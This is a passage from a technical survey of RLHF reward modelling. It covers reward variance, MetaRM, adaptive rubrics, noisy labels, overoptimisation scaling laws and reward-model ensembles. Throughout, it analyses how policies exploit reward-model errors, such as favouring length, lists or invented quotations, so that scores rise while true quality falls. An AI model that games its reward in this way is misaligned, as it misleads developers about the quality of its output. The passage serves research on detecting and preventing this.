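SAVE beat R2M on every measure, but its lead on AlpacaEval 2 was at most 1.3 points, which is within sampling error for 805 prompts. Training a new policy against SAVE's final reward model gave the best result on most measures. This suggests that the reward model's improvements were useful beyond the policy it trained with. Training the Qwen3 policy took 29 hours with SAVE and 26 with plain GRPO.

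R2M's gains were much smaller in Wang and colleagues' tests than in its own paper. With GRPO, Huang and colleagues reported length-controlled gains of 3.1 and 6.1 points for their two policies, while Wang and colleagues found 1.1 and 0.3. Both groups used the Qwen2.5 policy, whose raw win rate rose by 5.3 points in the R2M paper but fell by 3.4 in Wang and colleagues' tests. Wang and colleagues used a smaller reward model and a different judge and reference, so the results aren't directly comparable, but R2M's benefit evidently depends on the setup.

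### Which kinds of change these methods can address

None of these methods uses new human judgements, so none can detect preference drift. If the chatbot's users came to prefer short replies, DIAL and the unsupervised variant of Reward Learning on Policy would keep fitting the old preference for long ones. The synthetic variant would still choose preferred replies using scores learned from the old labels, and Mutual-Taught would treat any policy update towards longer replies as an improvement. R2M and SAVE could become more confident in the outdated preference.

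For user-mix shift, these methods can at most adapt to what new users ask. DIAL's results on Korean show that old preferences can carry over to new kinds of prompt when new users want the same things as old ones. The other methods could also train on new users' prompts, but their experiments don't test this. When voice users arrive, all the methods could learn from replies to voice users' questions, but none would learn that only 20% of those users like the longer reply.

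These methods were designed for policy shift, but they handle it under different conditions. DIAL and the unsupervised variant of Reward Learning on Policy, which has weaker evidence behind it, need old and new replies to differ mainly in ways unrelated to quality. The synthetic variant needs prompts on which the policy's replies agree and are usually right. Mutual-Taught needs each policy update to be a real improvement. R2M and SAVE need the reward model to rank most of the current replies correctly and to make mistakes that vary from one reply to the next. Both are least reliable once the policy has learned to exploit a feature that the reward model consistently overrates, such as length.

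A developer needs some labelled replies to check these conditions, but far fewer than retraining requires. With 200 human comparisons of the current policy's replies, the standard error of the reward model's measured accuracy is about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to tell whether the model still ranks most pairs correctly.

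## Reward variance and the power to tell responses apart

A reward model can rank every pair of replies correctly and still leave the policy almost unchanged. The update for each reply depends on how far its score is from the average for that prompt, so when all the scores are nearly equal, all the updates are nearly zero. Reward variance measures how far apart the scores are. For a prompt $x$, it is

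$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's replies. The last form takes two independent replies, squares the difference between their scores, and halves the average. If a policy is equally likely to write each of four replies that score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the reward variance is 3.5.

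Reward variance depends on which replies the policy is likely to produce, so the same reward model can have a high variance for one policy and a low one for another. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the variance, but multiplying them by 10 multiplies it by 100, so the variances of two reward models are comparable only if their scores are on the same scale.

Research on RLHF also uses "variance" for other quantities:

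| Quantity | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | The reply | The prompt, policy and reward model |
| Disagreement between reward models | The reward model | The prompt and replies |
| Sampling variance of a gradient estimate | The batch of sampled replies | The policy and reward model |
| Label noise | The judgement | The pair of replies |

If 100 reward models all score one reply 1 and another 5, the reward variance is large but the models don't disagree. Disagreement is a sign of uncertainty, so Asghari and colleagues use it to choose pairs for labelling. A single reward model can also predict its own uncertainty about each reply. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), penalising replies with uncertain scores led to better choices, as judged by a gold model.

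Sampling variance makes policy updates noisy. Using advantages instead of raw scores reduces this noise without biasing the gradient, as *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) explains, and leaves reward variance unchanged. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images and text, shows that when updates use advantages, a prompt's sampling variance equals its reward variance times a factor that doesn't depend on the rewards. Spreading the scores further apart therefore increases both the gradient and its noise.

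Label noise can lower reward variance indirectly. If 95% of labels favour one reply, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward difference is 2.94, but if only 70% do, it is 0.85.

### Why scores move closer together during training

In *MetaRM*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) sampled two replies to each of 1,000 prompts during PPO and computed the difference between their reward scores. The variance of these differences, which is twice the average reward variance, fell as training progressed. They conclude that the reward model was losing its ability to tell apart replies unlike those in its training data.

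The same fall would occur if the policy's replies had become more alike. The chatbot's linear reward model adds 1 point per hundred words. The standard deviation of its scores is 0.43 when reply lengths are spread evenly between 50 and 200 words, but only 0.12 once the policy writes only replies of 580 to 620 words. The reward model still adds the same amount per word, so the scores vary less only because the lengths do.

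A reward model whose scores level off above 200 words would instead score replies of 500 and 600 words almost equally, although 81% of people prefer the 500-word reply. But scores don't always converge outside the training data. The linear model wrongly scores the 600-word reply a full point higher than the 500-word one.

Low reward variance can also be correct. In this example, the true reward peaks at 300 words, and replies of 250 and 350 words both have true rewards within 0.08 of the peak. If the policy writes only such replies, even a perfect reward model gives them similar scores, because changing the length would improve them little.

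### Slow training with an accurate reward model

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the expected gradient for a prompt vanishes when the standard deviation of its rewards is small, even if the average reward is far from the best possible. This is easiest to see with a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number $\theta_y$ for each possible reply and turns these numbers into probabilities with a softmax. The expected score then changes at the rate

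$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_y}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y')\big]=\pi(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)$$

If two equally likely replies have scores 1 point apart, the rates are +0.25 and −0.25. If the scores are 0.01 apart, the rates are +0.0025 and −0.0025, although the ranking is the same.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that low reward variance also makes the higher derivatives small, so a gradient that starts small cannot grow quickly. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the initial policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. If $V$ is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's score, because the policy itself barely changes.

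They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of replies wrongly. This can happen when the accurate model gives all the likely replies nearly the same score, while the inaccurate one scores a single good reply much higher than everything else. Another theorem shows that which reward model is better can depend on the policy. A model that rewards only one particular reply works well for a policy that sometimes writes it, but produces almost no reward variance for a policy that practically never does.

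The theory assumes exact gradients and infinitely small training steps, and the theorems that compare reward models also assume tabular policies. The theory applies only to gradient-based training. If the developer instead samples several replies and keeps the highest-scoring one, only the order of the scores matters, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, with the reward model ArmoRM as the gold model. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons between the initial policy's own replies and comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset. They also built a perfectly accurate model with low variance by multiplying the gold scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts. The table gives each model's reward variance for the initial policy, with all the models on a common scale.

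| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's replies (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's replies | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |
| Gold model with reduced variance | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

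They then trained the policy with RLOO. After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in the score used for training. The rise in the gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's replies, and 0.94 with an average of the two, which was the best predictor. In the first couple of epochs, training on an imperfect reward model raised the gold score faster than training on the gold model. With longer training, the gold scores of policies trained on imperfect models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained on accurate models also reached a given gold score with less KL divergence from the initial policy.

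These correlations come from only about half a dozen reward models. When Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the correlation between reward variance and the rise in the gold score was only 0.41, although the average of variance and accuracy still had a correlation of 0.89 with that rise. The model with reduced variance is also an extreme case, because multiplying scores by 0.001 practically removes half of the prompts from training, so slower progress is unsurprising.

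### How MetaRM tries to restore the spread

MetaRM retrains the reward model to separate the current policy's replies without collecting new labels. For $k$ replies $s_1,\dots,s_k$ to the same prompt, it measures how well the scores separate them with

$$J=\frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j}\sigma\big(|r(x,s_i)-r(x,s_j)|\big)$$

For four replies, $J$ is 0.375 when all the scores are equal and approaches 0.75 as they move apart. Each training step works as follows:

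1. Take a batch of the original comparisons and a batch of replies from the current policy.
2. Compute the gradient of $J$ on the current replies and take a trial step that increases it, from the parameters $\phi$ to $\phi'=\phi+\eta\nabla J$.
3. Compute the gradient of the usual Bradley-Terry loss on the original comparisons, using the shifted parameters $\phi'$.
4. Apply that gradient to the original parameters, $\phi\leftarrow\phi-\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}(\phi')$.

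Dou and colleagues argue that this gives more weight to comparisons that also help to separate the current replies. It isn't clear that this happens, because step 4 starts from $\phi$ and so discards the trial step. For a linear reward model whose only parameter is its slope, the best fit to the 80-word and 160-word pair is a slope of 1.06 per hundred words. If each trial step adds 0.2, training settles when the slope after the trial step is 1.06, which leaves a slope of 0.86 once that step is discarded. The scores end up closer together than they would with ordinary training.

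A large network can fit the same comparisons in many ways, so it may behave differently. Dou and colleagues measured more widely spread scores after MetaRM training. The abstract of the published version, *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), describes the training as alternating between the two goals. If the code keeps the widening step, that would explain the wider spread.

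The MetaRM experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy and Anthropic's public comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. In each round, the reward model was retrained on the same comparisons and the latest policy's replies, and then the policy was trained with PPO. Human judges compared the resulting policy with the SFT model on 100 prompts per task. The table gives the policy's percentages of wins, ties and losses.

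| Round | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 / 39 / 17 | 48 / 32 / 20 |
| 2 | 65 / 27 / 8 | 63 / 28 / 9 |
| 3 | 69 / 29 / 2 | 72 / 22 / 6 |
| 4 | 65 / 23 / 12 | 68 / 27 / 5 |

With 100 prompts, a 4-point drop in the fourth round could easily be chance. But GPT-4's judgements also peaked in the third round on both tasks, and on summarisation both GPT-4 and human judgements improved until the fourth round and declined in the fifth. In the fourth round of dialogue training, the reward model's score kept rising while the perplexity of the replies, a measure of how unpredictable their wording is, began to fluctuate. The score was therefore no longer a reliable guide to when to stop training, and Dou and colleagues used GPT-4 or human judges to decide.

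Judges also preferred the third-round policy to one trained with ordinary PPO, by 67% to 5% on helpfulness and 58% to 18% on harmlessness. However, the experiment did not include a run of three rounds without the widening step, so some of this advantage may come from the extra policy training. Accuracy on held-out original comparisons was about the same as with ordinary training. This suggests that widening did little damage to the old ranking, but it doesn't show that widening ranked the current policy's replies correctly.

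### Wider scores are not always better

The effect of a wider spread depends on the training algorithm. The table shows the advantages for four replies that score 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and for the same replies with every score multiplied by 10.

| Original score | GRPO | GRPO, scores × 10 | RLOO | RLOO, scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
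| 0.8 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.07 | −0.67 |
| 0.7 | −1.34 | −1.34 | −0.20 | −2.00 |

When the differences between rewards grow tenfold, the reward variance rises a hundredfold, from 0.0125 to 1.25. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so its advantages stay the same, except for the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. RLOO's advantages become ten times as large, which has the same effect on the optimal policy as making the KL penalty a tenth as strong.

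GRPO can therefore learn from small differences in score, but it also magnifies meaningless ones. The two correct answers about colour films, for example, scored 7.469 and 7.719. In a group of two, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1, as if they had scored 1 and 9. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes this problem in image generation, where common reward models give similar images almost identical scores. The image model then learns mostly from tiny differences, and its score keeps rising while the images get worse.

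Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't solve the problem of low reward variance under RLOO either. It didn't change the results in preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues. Scaling amplifies the noise in the gradient estimate as much as the signal. Their optimiser, Adam, also divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels a common factor. Sampling more replies per prompt would reduce the noise, and training the reward model to leave a larger margin between good and bad replies might strengthen the signal. Razin and colleagues leave both ideas for future work.

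If the reward model ranks replies in the wrong order, a wider spread of scores does more harm. The linear reward model scores the earlier replies of 300, 400, 500 and 600 words 1 point apart, in the reverse of their true order. If the chatbot is equally likely to write each reply, the average true reward is 1.62. With $\beta=1$, the ideal policy for these scores writes the 600-word reply 64% of the time, and the average true reward falls to 0.64. If the scores were a tenth as far apart, the average would fall only to 1.51. MetaRM's measure $J$ is higher for the more harmful scores because it uses absolute differences, so it does not depend on which reply is better.

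Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy they tried, and the scores it gave rose the most during training. But it was inaccurate, so the gold score did not rise correspondingly.

A developer therefore has to check the spread of scores and their order separately, using several replies to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) finds that a judge model's scores can agree well with a reference overall but still be a poor guide to the best of several replies to one prompt. This happens when most of the agreement comes from differences between prompts. The paper tests only the selection of replies, but policy training also relies on score differences between replies to the same prompt.

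### Choosing prompts by variance at Meta

Reward variance can also help developers choose which prompts to train on. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team wanted prompts that the latest model handled badly. Picking the prompts whose replies had the lowest average scores, which is the usual approach, over-represented role-play and romantic chats fourfold.

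Longer conversations got systematically lower scores, whether or not the replies were worse. A low average can also reflect only the arbitrary constant in a conversation's Bradley-Terry scores. Nie and colleagues instead sampled several replies to each prompt and prioritized prompts with high reward variance. The constant doesn't affect the variance, and they argue that replies to difficult prompts vary more in quality. But elsewhere they describe choosing prompts with either low scores or high variance, so they may still have used average scores.

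They report no user test that isolates this choice. High variance can also come from an error in the reward model. If the model overrates emojis, for example, prompts where only some replies contain emojis will have high variance, and the developer will select the prompts that the error affects most.

Results from DPO give some support for choosing prompts this way. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) ranks prompts by how much preference probabilities vary between pairs of replies. Training on the top 10% of prompts gave better results than training on the full dataset.

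### Rubrics that change with the policy

Some developers replace the reward model with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a judge model uses to score replies. A rubric for emotional support might include one criterion for acknowledging the user's feelings and another for suggesting a next step. Once every reply to a prompt meets every criterion, all the scores are equal and the policy stops learning from that prompt.

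Combining the criteria into one score also reduces the spread of scores. If scores on five criteria are independent and have equal variance, their average has a fifth of that variance. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) scored 16 replies per prompt and found that separate scores for qualities such as accuracy and completeness varied more than the combined score.

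Two papers from 2026 propose updating the rubric as the policy improves. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first examined EvoLM, an existing method that alternates on a fixed schedule between training the policy and training a rubric generator. At step 200, 32% of prompts had replies with identical scores. The share was 27% to 29% from step 400 to step 800, then rose to 44% by step 1,000.

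Their own method, RACE, checks why the scores for a prompt are nearly equal. It measures how much the replies differ in wording, by counting distinct three-word sequences, and in meaning, by comparing their embeddings. If the replies are alike on both measures, RACE skips the prompt. If they differ, it blames the rubric and stores the highest-scored and lowest-scored replies. When too many prompts have uniformly high scores, RACE pauses policy training and trains the rubric generator on the stored pairs. A new rubric earns a reward of

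$$\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{m_{\text{new}}}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

where $m_{\text{old}}$ is the old score of the higher-scored reply minus that of the lower-scored one, and $m_{\text{new}}$ is the same difference under the new rubric. A rubric that reverses the old order gets a negative reward.

This is circular in the same way as training a reward model on its own labels. The old rubric determines which reply should win, but RACE stores the pair because that rubric's scores barely separated the replies. If the scores were tied, a fixed rule picks the winner, and the generator learns to justify an arbitrary choice.

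Even so, the rubrics became more accurate as well as more decisive. On RewardBench 2, where the better reply is known, a judge scored 49.2% with RACE's rubrics and 46.0% with EvoLM's. The RACE policy averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM, and its share of prompts with identical scores stayed at about 24% late in training. But the eight benchmarks test mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge in single replies, so they are weak evidence about dialogue.

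*Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts individual criteria instead. Its method, CoCA, has the policy answer each prompt with and without seeing the rubric. If every reply meets a criterion, a language model makes it stricter. If no reply in either group meets it, the language model relaxes it so that partial success counts. The judge then rescores the replies on the changed criteria.

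CoCA was tested on medical, scientific and psychological questions, which are closer to what people ask a chat assistant. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, it averaged 66.4 on seven benchmarks, compared with 64.0 for ordinary rubric-based training and 65.4 for another method that updates rubrics during training. With the 4-billion-parameter version, it beat ordinary rubric-based training on average but did worse on HeartBench, one of the two psychological benchmarks. CoCA also trains the policy to imitate its own behavior when shown the rubric, so changing the criteria accounts for only part of the gain.

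The language model that rewrites a criterion has to preserve its intent and weight. If users came to prefer shorter replies, CoCA could still tighten a criterion that rewards thoroughness.

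## Overfitting in the reward model and in the policy

A wide spread of scores does harm when the reward model ranks replies wrongly, often because of overfitting. Both the reward model and the policy can overfit. A reward model overfits its comparisons when it memorises mistaken labels or relies on surface features, such as length or emojis, that happen to go with the preferred replies. A policy overfits the reward model when training finds replies that the reward model overrates and makes them increasingly common.

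Developers usually check a reward model on held-out comparisons. This can catch overfitting to the training comparisons, but it is poor at detecting errors that a policy will exploit. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the SFT model's replies contains an invented quotation, and that the reward model adds 5 points for it even though it makes the reply no better. Only about 0.2% of held-out pairs include such a reply, so the error can lower the measured accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points. With $\beta=0.5$, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of an invented quotation by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the scores are otherwise equal, 96% of its replies then contain one, at a KL divergence of only 6.4 nats from the SFT model.

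Real reward models with the same held-out accuracy can also disagree about which reply is best. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the language model T5 that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. At the largest size, the 25 reward models averaged 69.2% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs picked different replies as the best of 16 more than half the time. On summarisation, training a policy against one reward model made the reward models disagree more.

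### Correcting mistaken labels

People often disagree about which reply is better. At Anthropic, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) looked for mistaken labels by training ten reward models on the same Anthropic comparisons in different orders. For each comparison, they subtracted the rejected reply's score from the chosen reply's score and averaged the result over the ten models.

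The average $m$ was negative for about a quarter of the training comparisons, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected reply higher even though they had trained on the opposite label. When GPT-4 relabelled the held-out comparisons, its labels matched the originals on 95.6% of the 500 comparisons with the highest averages, 54.4% of those with averages near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest.

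The averages can guide three changes to training:

- Label flipping swaps the chosen and rejected replies in the comparisons with the lowest averages.
- Label smoothing treats a label as probably right instead of certainly right. If $p$ is the predicted probability of the recorded choice, the loss becomes $-(1-\alpha)\log p-\alpha\log(1-p)$. An ordinary label keeps pushing the two scores apart without limit. With $\alpha=0.1$, the loss is lowest at $p=0.9$, a score difference of 2.2.
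- An adaptive margin demands a larger lead where the ten models see a clearer preference. The loss becomes $-\log\sigma(r_c-r_r-m)$, where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected replies. (The paper prints $m$ outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training.) With $m=2$, a lead of 2 has a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.13, so training keeps widening the gap. With $m=-2$, a tie has a loss of only 0.13, so a suspect label has little influence.

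With ordinary training, accuracy on the original held-out labels peaked after about 4,500 steps and then fell. One pass through the data takes about 4,800 steps, so the decline began roughly when the reward model started to see the same comparisons again. Flipping and smoothing gave steadier accuracy on labels that GPT-4 produced or agreed with, and made PPO more stable without a KL penalty. GPT-4 judged the resulting policies much better on harmful prompts, but the gain on helpfulness was smaller.

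On the original held-out labels, ordinary training did better than flipping or smoothing. Wang and colleagues attribute this to noise that the training and held-out labels share. Their explanation holds only if GPT-4 is right where it disagrees with the annotators. A label that the ten reward models contradict may be a mistake, or it may reflect what a minority wants. Suppose voice users supply 10% of the labels and mostly prefer short replies, and the reward models' input doesn't include the channel. All ten models learn the text users' preference for length, and flipping changes the voice users' labels that favor short replies into labels that favor long ones.

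Voting among reward models also helps little with surface features, because all ten can learn the same shortcut. On the tenth of comparisons with the strongest preferences, the training loss fell quickly towards zero while the held-out loss rose. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was learning simple patterns, and smoothing reduced the problem. To address such features in Meta's character models, Nie and colleagues filter out pairs based on how much the replies differ in length or number of emojis, and track how common each stylistic feature is among chosen and rejected replies.

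### Measuring accuracy when annotators disagree

Label noise can hide whether training has improved a reward model. In an experiment at Meta, three annotators independently judged each pair of replies in a set from user traffic. Nie and colleagues trained reward models on the unanimous pairs only, on all three labels for every pair, or on one randomly chosen label per pair. They tested each model on one random label per pair and on unanimous pairs. The table gives the accuracy in percent for ordinary reward models and for pairwise models, which take both replies as input together.

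| Training labels | Ordinary, one label | Ordinary, unanimous | Pairwise, one label | Pairwise, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 59.0 | 66.8 | 59.1 | 67.1 |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0 | 70.9 | 60.6 | 72.9 |
| All three labels | 58.9 | 70.6 | 61.5 | 72.1 |
| One random label | 60.2 | 71.0 | 60.7 | 72.5 |

The ordinary reward models' accuracy on single labels stayed at about 59% to 60% after training, while their accuracy on unanimous pairs rose from 66.8% to about 71%. The pairwise models did improve on single labels, but less than half as much as on unanimous pairs. Training on unanimous pairs had no consistent advantage over training on single labels, so the noise in single labels affected the accuracy measurements more than the training. Nie and colleagues caution that this may not hold for tasks that depend on factual precision.

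Noisy labels can hide drift in the same way. If each label has a 70% chance of favouring the better reply, any change in the reward model's true accuracy appears only 40% as large. A drop from 80% to 70% is measured as a drop from 62% to 58%. Distinguishing this drop from chance takes about 1,150 of these labels at each date, compared with about 140 perfect labels. Steady accuracy on a few hundred single labels is therefore weak evidence that preferences haven't changed.

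Nie and colleagues conclude that evaluation needs several annotators per pair. Keeping only unanimous pairs makes a change look larger but takes more labels. In this example, three annotators agree on only 37% of pairs, and detecting the same drop takes about 1,700 labels at each date. If the developer has plenty of pairs, labeling more of them once each gives more information for the same money. Requiring unanimity also removes many of the pairs on which opinion is divided, and a preference that falls from 70% to 35% passes through an even split.

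### How true quality rises and then falls

Even with perfect labels, a policy can exploit what the reward model has failed to learn. Gao and colleagues measured this by fitting curves to the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the two. The gain in gold score is

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

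where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from experiments with up to 1,000 replies per prompt, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't hold very close to the starting point, where its slope becomes infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this formula also describes the win rates of methods like DPO, which train no separate reward model. In deployment, Meta's version 12 similarly had rising scores but worse results.

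The constants $a$ and $b$ correspond to different kinds of error. Random noise in the scores makes the true gain smaller than the reward model predicts, which lowers $a$, but noise wouldn't by itself make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, and so most of $b$, to replies outside the reward model's training data. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not overoptimise sooner.

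In these experiments, a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

The formula also gives a rough prediction for iterated RLHF. If $k$ rounds cover the same total distance as one, each with a fresh reward model and the same constants, the final gold score is higher by $b\,d\log k$. A second round adds $0.69\,bd$, while a fourth adds only $0.29\,bd$. Wolf and colleagues also saw smaller improvements after the third round, although they restarted the policy each time, which this calculation doesn't account for.

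Gao and colleagues found no equally simple formula for the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues have since derived an upper limit on the gain in true reward from $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ nats:

$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma_r\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of true reward among replies, and $p$ is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise the limit but can still lead to overoptimisation. With $p=0.01$, the limit stops rising at about 3.7 nats for 2,000 comparisons and about 8.7 nats for 300,000, so collecting 150 times as many comparisons raises the highest possible gain by only about half.

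In the simulation, the peak gold score closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, though $\log M$ fitted almost as well. The theory treats the rewards of different replies as independent, so a comparison gives no information about similar replies, but a real reward model generalises. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement. A developer therefore can't simply use the formula to set a KL limit for PPO.

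### Conservative scores from several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, a reply that exploits one of them should get lower scores from the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways. They took the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

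$$r_{\text{penalised}}(x,y)=\bar r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(r_i(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of the $k$ scores for one reply and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table applies the three rules to invented scores, with $\lambda=0.5$.

| Reply | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
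| Bad, overrated by one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Bad, overrated by all five | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 |

The mean gives the reply that one model overrates a higher score than the good reply, while the two conservative rules score the good reply higher. All three rules give the highest score to the bad reply that every model overrates.

Coste and colleagues tested these rules with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller reward models. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 replies, all three rules raised the final gold score, by up to about 30% over the average single reward model. With 25% of the labels deliberately reversed, the gain was up to 70% to 75%. Neither conservative rule led to overoptimisation, but taking the mean did when the labels were noisy.

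With PPO, the conservative rules alone reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without notably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimisation required a coefficient of 0.2, which considerably lowered the final gold score.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human labels. They trained the reward models to keep the sum of the two scores in each comparison close to zero, so that arbitrary constants wouldn't distort the lowest score or the median. When a single model picked the best of several summaries, its choices beat the SFT model's summaries 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of five models from one pretraining run reached 87.3%, and an ensemble from five different runs reached 90%. The rule for combining scores mattered little, and the plain mean was usually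 the best or close to it.

Both kinds of ensemble still allowed the policy to exploit errors shared by their members. About 8% of both preferred and rejected replies in the helpfulness data contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's replies contained them. Summaries doubled in length, and policies trained for factual accuracy left numbers out of their summaries. A judge model trained on the same comparisons detected less of the decline than PaLM 2, which wasn't trained on them, so evaluators can share these errors too.

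### Why shared errors go unnoticed

Disagreement measures how much the models' scores differ, not how far they are from the true reward. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, each with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging five models lowers the standard deviation of the total error from 1.41 to 1.10. Adding more models can't bring it below 1, and the shared part doesn't affect their disagreement. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for ideally trained policies. If the models' errors are unbiased, the policy approaches the one the true reward would produce as the ensemble grows, but averaging doesn't remove errors that the models share.

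Shared errors are especially likely to appear on replies far from the training data. Suppose five linear reward models for the chatbot are all fitted to replies of 50 to 200 words, and their slopes average 1 point per hundred words, with a standard deviation of 0.05. They score a 600-word reply at 6 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a 300-word reply at 3, with a standard deviation of 0.15. A disagreement penalty with $\lambda=0.5$ reduces the longer reply's lead only from 3 to 2.97, although on the true curve used earlier the longer reply should trail by 2.66. The penalty is small because all five models extrapolate in the same wrong direction and so disagree very little.

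Weight averaging combines reward models with less computation. WARM, a method that Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2024, averages the parameters of several fine-tuned reward models into one network. For linear models on the same features, the resulting score is exactly the mean of the individual models' scores. For large networks, this is only approximate, and the networks normally need to start from the same pretrained model so that their parameters correspond.

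Weight averaging has two drawbacks. A single averaged network gives no measure of disagreement between models, so the developer can't penalise uncertain replies. Eisenstein and colleagues note that work on weight averaging has used only models from the same pretraining run, while their own best ensembles combined models from different runs.

### Newer ways to estimate uncertainty

Ensembles are now one of several ways to estimate how reliable a score is. Training and running several reward models takes extra memory and computation, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aimed for an estimate that developers could add to a reward model they had already trained. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) takes uncertainty estimates from an ensemble or from a language model's answers to prompts, and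 uses them in policy training. *RewardUQ* (2026) provides a common framework for comparing such methods, and describes earlier work that uses uncertainty to penalise replies or filter them out.

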